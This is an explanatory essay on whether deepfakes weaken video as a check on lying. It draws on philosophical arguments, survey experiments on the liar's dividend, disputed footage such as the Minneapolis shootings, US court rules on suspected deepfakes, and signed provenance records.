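Forgers need people to trust videos, but that gives them little reason to hold back, because each forger gets the whole benefit of a fake while everyone shares the resulting loss of trust. Even if faking and trust reached a stable balance, videos might carry much less information than they do now. Some people also benefit from distrust, such as propagandists and anyone hoping to dismiss a real recording as fake (the "liar's dividend").

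### The videos people want to fake

The point about cat videos depends on averaging over all videos, most of which nobody has a serious reason to fake. In a 2022 paper, Harris explains why this average can mislead and asks when fakes prevent people from gaining knowledge from genuine material.

A natural answer is that convincing fakes of a relevant kind must exist. Harris objects with a case where a politician's opponents are about to fake a video of the politician using a slur, but cancel the plan because a genuine one turns up. Viewers could easily have been watching a fake, even though none exists.

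The mere possibility of fakes does not stop people from learning from videos. Film studios could fake video long before deepfakes, yet people still learned from it, just as they learned from one another even though anyone can lie. Harris concludes that knowledge is at risk when fakes have a propensity to occur, which depends largely on how easily people can make or remove them and how strongly they want to.

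This view explains why a video of a politician using a slur is more doubtful than one of her repeating a platitude, though both are equally easy to fake. It also explains why the large number of pornographic deepfakes doesn't make a recorded speech suspect. Harris compares this to a used-car lot, where the dealers' lies are a reason to doubt what they say about the cars but not what people say about unrelated matters.

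His argument concerns knowledge, which many philosophers think requires more than a true and probable belief. Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, describe a radiologist who correctly judges a scan to be free of tumours, unaware that a hacker has added fake tumours to the other scans in the batch. They doubt that the radiologist knows the scan is clear, because picking up a different one would have led to a false belief. The case is based on a 2019 experiment that tested whether three radiologists could spot fake tumours.

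Rini's backstop doesn't require viewers to have knowledge in this demanding sense. A liar has good reason to fear a video that makes the truth 98.5% likely, whether or not viewers count as knowing it. But the propensity to fake still matters to her argument, because it affects some recordings much more than others. Hardly anyone would bother to fake an ordinary street scene, so footage of one remains good evidence. Sorell's objections suggest, however, that recordings mainly discipline people who expect a challenge, such as suspects and politicians, and in those cases somebody often has a motive to fake a video. Easily made fakes therefore weaken the backstop most in the cases where it has the most effect.

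### Trusting the source

Harris still thinks philosophers have overstated the danger. In *Video on demand* (2021), he argues that a video's force as evidence comes partly from its source. People may be unconvinced by a very realistic video from a dubious source, yet persuaded by a poor one from a source they trust. He compares this to Halloween, when children can safely collect sweets from houses they trust even if rumours of poisoned sweets elsewhere are true.

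Harris develops the idea in a later essay, *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, with a thought experiment from the philosopher Barry Stroud. A man wakes up locked in a room full of televisions and cannot check the pictures against the world outside. Even if the pictures are all consistent, he can't be sure that they show real events. Descartes had a similar doubt about his own senses and answered it by arguing that God would not systematically deceive him. Harris thinks that trustworthy sources, such as reputable news organisations, can play a similar role for video.

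In the bribery example, a careful broadcaster might check the video and keep the false-positive rate at 0.001, so its viewers could be 98.5% sure. If an anonymous account posted the same clip, the rate might be 0.1, and viewers should be only 40% sure.

The solution works only if people trust the right sources and those sources stay secure. In July 2020 hackers promoted a bitcoin scam from the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than 100 other prominent users. Harris replies that getting a fake onto a trusted channel is still harder than making one. He also acknowledges that people can distrust good sources, as did those who decided the film director Stanley Kubrick might have helped fake the Moon landing.

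Careful broadcasters also have to leave out genuine videos they can't verify. Suppose a broadcaster shows only one in ten of the videos it would once have shown, whether genuine or fake. Its viewers can rely on what they see as much as before, but a guilty politician's chance of being on the news falls from 60% to 6%. So reliable sources protect viewers from false beliefs better than they preserve the deterrent effect that Rini cares about.

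Habgood-Coote notes that, on Rini's view, anyone who ranks videos by their source has already conceded that deepfakes have changed what kind of evidence videos are. Harris partly accepted this in 2021, suggesting in a note that video might become less able to provide perceptual knowledge, while some footage could still provide testimonial knowledge to people who trusted its source. In his later essay, he calls this contrast between past and present an oversimplification because, as Habgood-Coote also points out, people have always been able to manipulate videos.

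The concession matters little if a backstop only has to be independent of the person it checks. A broadcaster with no stake in the bribery case can still contradict the politician, so viewers don't have to trust either side's word.

### Witnesses whom nobody knows

People who can't get a trusted organisation to vouch for them lose much more. Brookings' *The threat posed by deepfakes to marginalized communities* warns that doubts about video may particularly harm people whom society is already less likely to believe. Its main example, which Rini also uses, is bystanders' videos of police violence. These videos worked partly because the public didn't have to know or trust the person filming.

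Suppose that two people, in separate incidents, accuse a police officer of hitting someone. Before seeing any video, the public thinks there is a 50% chance that a respected witness is right but only a 10% chance that a distrusted one is. Each witness then produces a video. With the figures from the bribery example, a false-positive rate of 0.001 means that the videos raise these probabilities to 99.8% and 98.5%, so the difference in standing hardly matters. If the rate is 0.1, the videos raise them only to 86% and 40%, so the public should believe the respected witness but not the distrusted one, although their videos are equally good. The gap grows if viewers also think that the distrusted witness is more likely to have faked the video.

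Videos from unknown people can still be effective. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, describes a recent case from Minneapolis in *It's getting harder but not impossible to film, verify and preserve* (2026). Early that year, bystanders and independent observers filmed violence by federal immigration agents. Their footage contradicted official statements and forced politicians and institutions to respond. After agents killed a resident, Alex Pretti, someone used AI to make an image from real footage clearer and more dramatic. The image circulated, and people used it to discredit the authentic evidence. WITNESS treats this as an example of the liar's dividend.

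Several people had filmed in Minneapolis, which makes a convincing fake much less likely. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1, three videos from unconnected people would raise the probability of an event from 10% to 96%. Someone who films an officer alone on an otherwise empty street would need a newsroom willing to investigate, or a provenance record that viewers trusted, for their video to be as convincing as it once would have been.

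## Evidence on whether recordings still correct and deter falsehood

Experiments, public disputes and court cases give some idea of how much weight people give to a disputed recording, which the bribery example can't show because its figures were made up. Most of this evidence concerns acute correction, where a recording exposes a false account after the event. Much less concerns passive regulation, the effect on what people say when they know a recording may exist.

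### Crying "fake" in experiments

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno 2024, *American Political Science Review*) reports five survey experiments, with 15,287 American adults, on whether politicians keep more support when they dismiss real scandals as fake. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans who no longer held office, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician, while others saw a statement, written by the researchers, dismissing the story as fake. One version of the statement suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents and appealed to the politician's own side. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

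In two of the experiments, some people watched the scandal on video while others read a transcript of the same clip. Some then saw the politician dismiss it as fake, either by appealing to general doubt or by blaming opponents. Among transcript readers, these dismissals raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations, which political psychologists would call a small to medium effect. In the first experiment, about 44% of transcript readers who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who saw a dismissal. Among video viewers, neither kind of dismissal raised support in February 2021. When the researchers repeated the experiment in November 2022 with 4,432 people, the appeal to general doubt again failed among video viewers, but blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

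This is mostly good news for the backstop. The 2022 result is a warning, though, because the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%, and Chesney and Citron predicted that the dividend would grow as people learned about them. But the second experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different pool of participants, and either difference could explain the result. If awareness of deepfakes were the cause, the appeal to general doubt would probably have worked better too. Both experiments came before anyone could make a realistic clip from a written description, so the excuse may be more persuasive now.

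Schiff and colleagues generally found no loss of trust in the media after a politician called a story fake. This doesn't refute Rini, who predicts that distrust will follow repeated disputes and is concerned with recordings, not the media in general. They also found that calling the story fake worked better than apologising and at least as well as a plain denial. A politician may therefore gain just by denying the story, whether or not anyone believes it is fake. In another experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the gain.

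In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 people versions of a political deepfake. It deceived only about 15 to 17% of them, but left many more unsure. People who saw a deceptive version were more often unsure than those who saw one that explained the trick. However, Twomey, Ching and colleagues point out in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (2023) that the study had no comparison group who saw no deepfake. They also cite research in which training helped people to spot deepfakes but made them 9% worse at recognising genuine material, which is a small version of the reflexive distrust Rini predicts.

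Twomey and colleagues collected 4,869 tweets from the first seven months of 2022 about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine. Much of the misinformation they found was people calling genuine material fake. Some users believed that world leaders were dead and that deepfakes had replaced them. But every tweet in the collection contained the word "deepfake", so the study can't show how common such doubts were among people who watched footage of the war.

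The 2025 review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* covers 22 studies of how deepfakes affect viewers, all of which measured the effect immediately after viewing. This is a serious gap for testing Rini's argument, because she expects trust to wear away over years.

### Disputes over real footage

In January 2026, videos refuted an official account within about a day. Kristi Noem, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, said that Alex Pretti had approached officers in Minneapolis with a pistol and that they killed him after he resisted their attempts to disarm him. Bystanders' videos showed that he never drew a weapon. He was filming with his phone when officers pepper-sprayed him and grappled him to the ground, according to WUTC's *Videos refute DHS account of fatal shooting in Minneapolis* (2026). *Trump officials' statements about Alex Pretti's fatal shooting by Border Patrol agents* (Ramirez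 Uribe, 2026) reported that two days after the shooting, the government had still given no evidence for its early statements that Pretti had attacked anyone. Less than three weeks earlier, an immigration officer had killed another resident, Renee Good. Officials called her a "domestic terrorist" before video raised questions about that account too, according to The Daily Beast's *Multiple Videos Undercut DHS Account of VA Nurse's Killing in Minneapolis*.

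The AI-altered image that WITNESS described gave people an excuse to doubt the footage of Pretti's death, but the dispute did not amount to a backstop crisis, because exposing the image as altered did not discredit the bystanders' videos.

The case is less encouraging about passive regulation. *Video Analyses at Odds with DHS Statements on Minneapolis Shooting* recounts that officials made their claims within hours of a confrontation that bystanders had filmed on a city street. The likelihood of a video either didn't deter the officials from lying or, if they were repeating what agents had told them, didn't make them check first. Still, one failure can't show how well the deterrent usually works, because nobody hears the lies it prevents.

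A dispute at the White House in September 2025 came closer to Rini's imaginary case of Nixon calling his own tape a fake. A video appeared to show someone throwing a bag out of an upstairs window. President Trump told reporters that AI had probably generated it, although his press office had already treated it as genuine and attributed it to maintenance work. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI. This was not a backstop crisis, because the video mattered little and his own staff had made his dismissal hard to believe. But his remark shows that at least one powerful speaker had noticed that AI could be used as an excuse.

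In France, the accusation was vaguer. On 21 October 2026, four days after serious riots, President Emmanuel Macron said that AI-generated images were circulating of events that never happened in France. He had some grounds, because journalists had found apparently synthetic pictures alongside livestreams of real violence and looting. But according to *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on agency reports, he didn't identify the images or explain how anyone knew they were fake. This wasn't a backstop crisis either, because no particular recording was in dispute. Still, a general warning may spread more distrust than a false claim about one clip, since nobody can refute it by checking a particular clip.

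These are only three cases, and well-known footage of public places is easier to check than most. A secret recording of two people in a room, such as the one of Junichi Fukuda, would be a harder test. The excuse is also not entirely new. Schiff and colleagues note that in 2017 an American mayor, Jim Fouts, called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes", even though experts had confirmed them.

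### What courts do with a suspected deepfake

Judges can demand reasons from a person who calls a recording fake, and they can punish someone who submits a fake as real. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, claimants without a lawyer asked for judgment without a trial and submitted fake videos of a supposed witness as real. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the speaker was monotone and "generally robotic", and that her mouth didn't match her words, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. One file's metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus. The judge saw this as a problem because Apple's generative AI needs a much newer phone, as eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) explains.

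Judge Kolakowski threw out the case in September 2025 to show the public that the court had "zero tolerance" for deepfakes as evidence, a phrase quoted in Legal Tech News' *Alameda County Judge Says Plaintiff Used AI-Generated Fake Evidence, Tosses Case* (2025). She refused to reconsider in November, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*. Her ruling is a real deterrent for people who have to give a court their names. But the case offers little assurance about better deepfakes, because these were clumsy enough that she could see something was wrong by watching them.

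US federal courts set a low bar for authenticating recordings. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is genuine, and the word of a knowledgeable witness is normally sufficient. This supports Habgood-Coote's point that recordings depend partly on people. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a draft Rule 901(c) for suspected deepfakes. Anyone who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party relying on the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not genuine. A witness's word would not ordinarily be enough at that stage, because an honest witness may mistake a deepfake for a genuine recording.

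The committee's draft note also discusses the liar's dividend, arguing that judges can already stop lawyers from telling juries that nobody can believe anything they see. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the defendant's case. In 2021 another court reversed a judgment for the defence after its lawyer had called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without basis. Rini's politician, whose staff announce that the person on screen was an actor, would therefore need evidence to make that claim in court, though no judge could keep it from the public.

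The committee doesn't think a deepfake rule is warranted yet but wants one ready in case that changes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had faced a deepfake challenge. This suggests that few people in court falsely claim recordings are fake, because judges would notice the accusation. It can't show that deepfakes are rare there, since judges can't report the ones they miss.

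A separate draft, Rule 707, covers evidence that a party openly presents as AI output, such as a program's comparison of two artworks. The judiciary's Standing Committee sent it back for further study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* reports that the advisory committee planned an October symposium on whether either rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. Ontario is further along, with draft civil rules that cover both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

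Fear of deepfakes can also reduce the number of genuine recordings. The US judiciary's policymaking body cited deepfakes when it opposed two bills to bring cameras into federal courtrooms, according to Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras*.

### Signed recordings

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, describing where the file came from and how people have edited it. When a camera saves a video, it computes a short code, called a hash, from the contents. Changing even one pixel would produce a different hash. The camera signs the hash with a secret key, usually along with details such as the time and the device. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate from a trusted organisation confirms whose key it is. If someone edits the video with compatible software, the software adds a signed entry describing the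 change.

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the file since a particular device or program signed it, but not that the scene was real. A camera that signs its files would have signed footage of the toy boats in the newsreels of 1898, and it might sign a deepfake that somebody filmed from a screen. Anyone who stole the secret key could sign anything. A missing record proves little, because many cameras don't create one and websites often remove it from uploaded files.

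Some companies add watermarks, hidden patterns that special software can detect, to the pictures and videos their AI systems generate. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) reports that in October 2026 fact-checkers used OpenAI's Verify tool on a video of a police officer rescuing a bear cub. They found a watermark called SynthID, which showed that OpenAI's software had made the video. A watermark can expose a fake, but the lack of one can't prove that a recording is genuine, since the forger may have used software that doesn't add watermarks.

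Signing is still far from universal. Technology companies and news organisations have developed a common standard, C2PA, and Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, signs the photographs it takes. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to mark the output of certain generative systems in machine-readable form, with a transition period for some existing systems, as Popular AI notes. This requirement covers synthetic material, so it doesn't lead to a bystander's genuine video being signed.

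Signed recordings require viewers to trust the manufacturer and whoever issued the certificate. They could still serve as a backstop, because a phone company normally has no interest in whether a politician took a bribe. If forging a signature were as hard as faking a video once was, a signed video in the bribery example would again make guilt about 98.5% likely. Signed recordings are weaker evidence when the accused is a government that can pressure the manufacturer. Signing also doesn't help witnesses who have older phones or who remove the signed record to protect their identity. Viewers who get used to signatures may trust these witnesses' videos even less.

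### Whether recordings keep people honest

The experiments described here tested audiences, not the effect of passive regulation on speakers. A direct test would give people a reason to misreport an event, tell half of them that a camera may have filmed it, and compare their accounts. Telling some of that half how easy it is to fake a video would show whether deepfakes weaken any deterrent effect. Rini reports no such measurement.

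If Rini is right, deepfakes could make some lies worthwhile by reducing belief in recordings. Suppose a lie would gain a speaker 20 units of whatever they care about, exposure would lose them 100, and there is a 30% chance that somebody recorded the event. If people believe recordings 95% of the time, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.95 × 100, or 28.5, which is more than the gain. If people believe recordings only half the time, the expected loss falls to 15, which is less than the gain. The speaker can expect to benefit from lying once the rate of belief drops below two-thirds.

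This loss of trust changes whether someone lies only when the lie would gain them between 15 and 28.5. Recordings still deter lies with smaller gains, such as 10, and never deterred those with larger gains, such as 40. More cameras can make up for the lost trust. If they double the chance of a recording to 60%, the expected penalty is 30 even when people believe recordings only half the time.

Signatures would have to be fairly common to restore the deterrent. Suppose the chance of a recording stays at 30%, viewers believe signed recordings 95% of the time and unsigned ones 50% of the time, and speakers can't tell in advance which kind will turn up. Lying then stops being worthwhile only when about 37% of recordings are signed. If viewers become more suspicious and believe unsigned recordings only 30% of the time, about 56% must be signed.

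Rini's fourth premise also requires that no other check makes up for the loss. In the example, speakers may worry about witnesses, documents or fact-checkers. If these add an expected penalty of 10, the total is 25 even when people believe recordings only half the time, which still outweighs the gain from lying. The threat of losing a lawsuit, as the claimants in *Mendones* did, could easily add that much, but in a private meeting, other checks may add almost nothing.

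The calculation also supports Sorell's doubts about everyday talk. A recording of a street corner can't embarrass anyone unless a listener bothers to find it. If one listener in a hundred would do so, the expected penalty for exaggerating a story to friends is small whether people believe recordings 95% of the time (below 0.3) or half the time (0.15).
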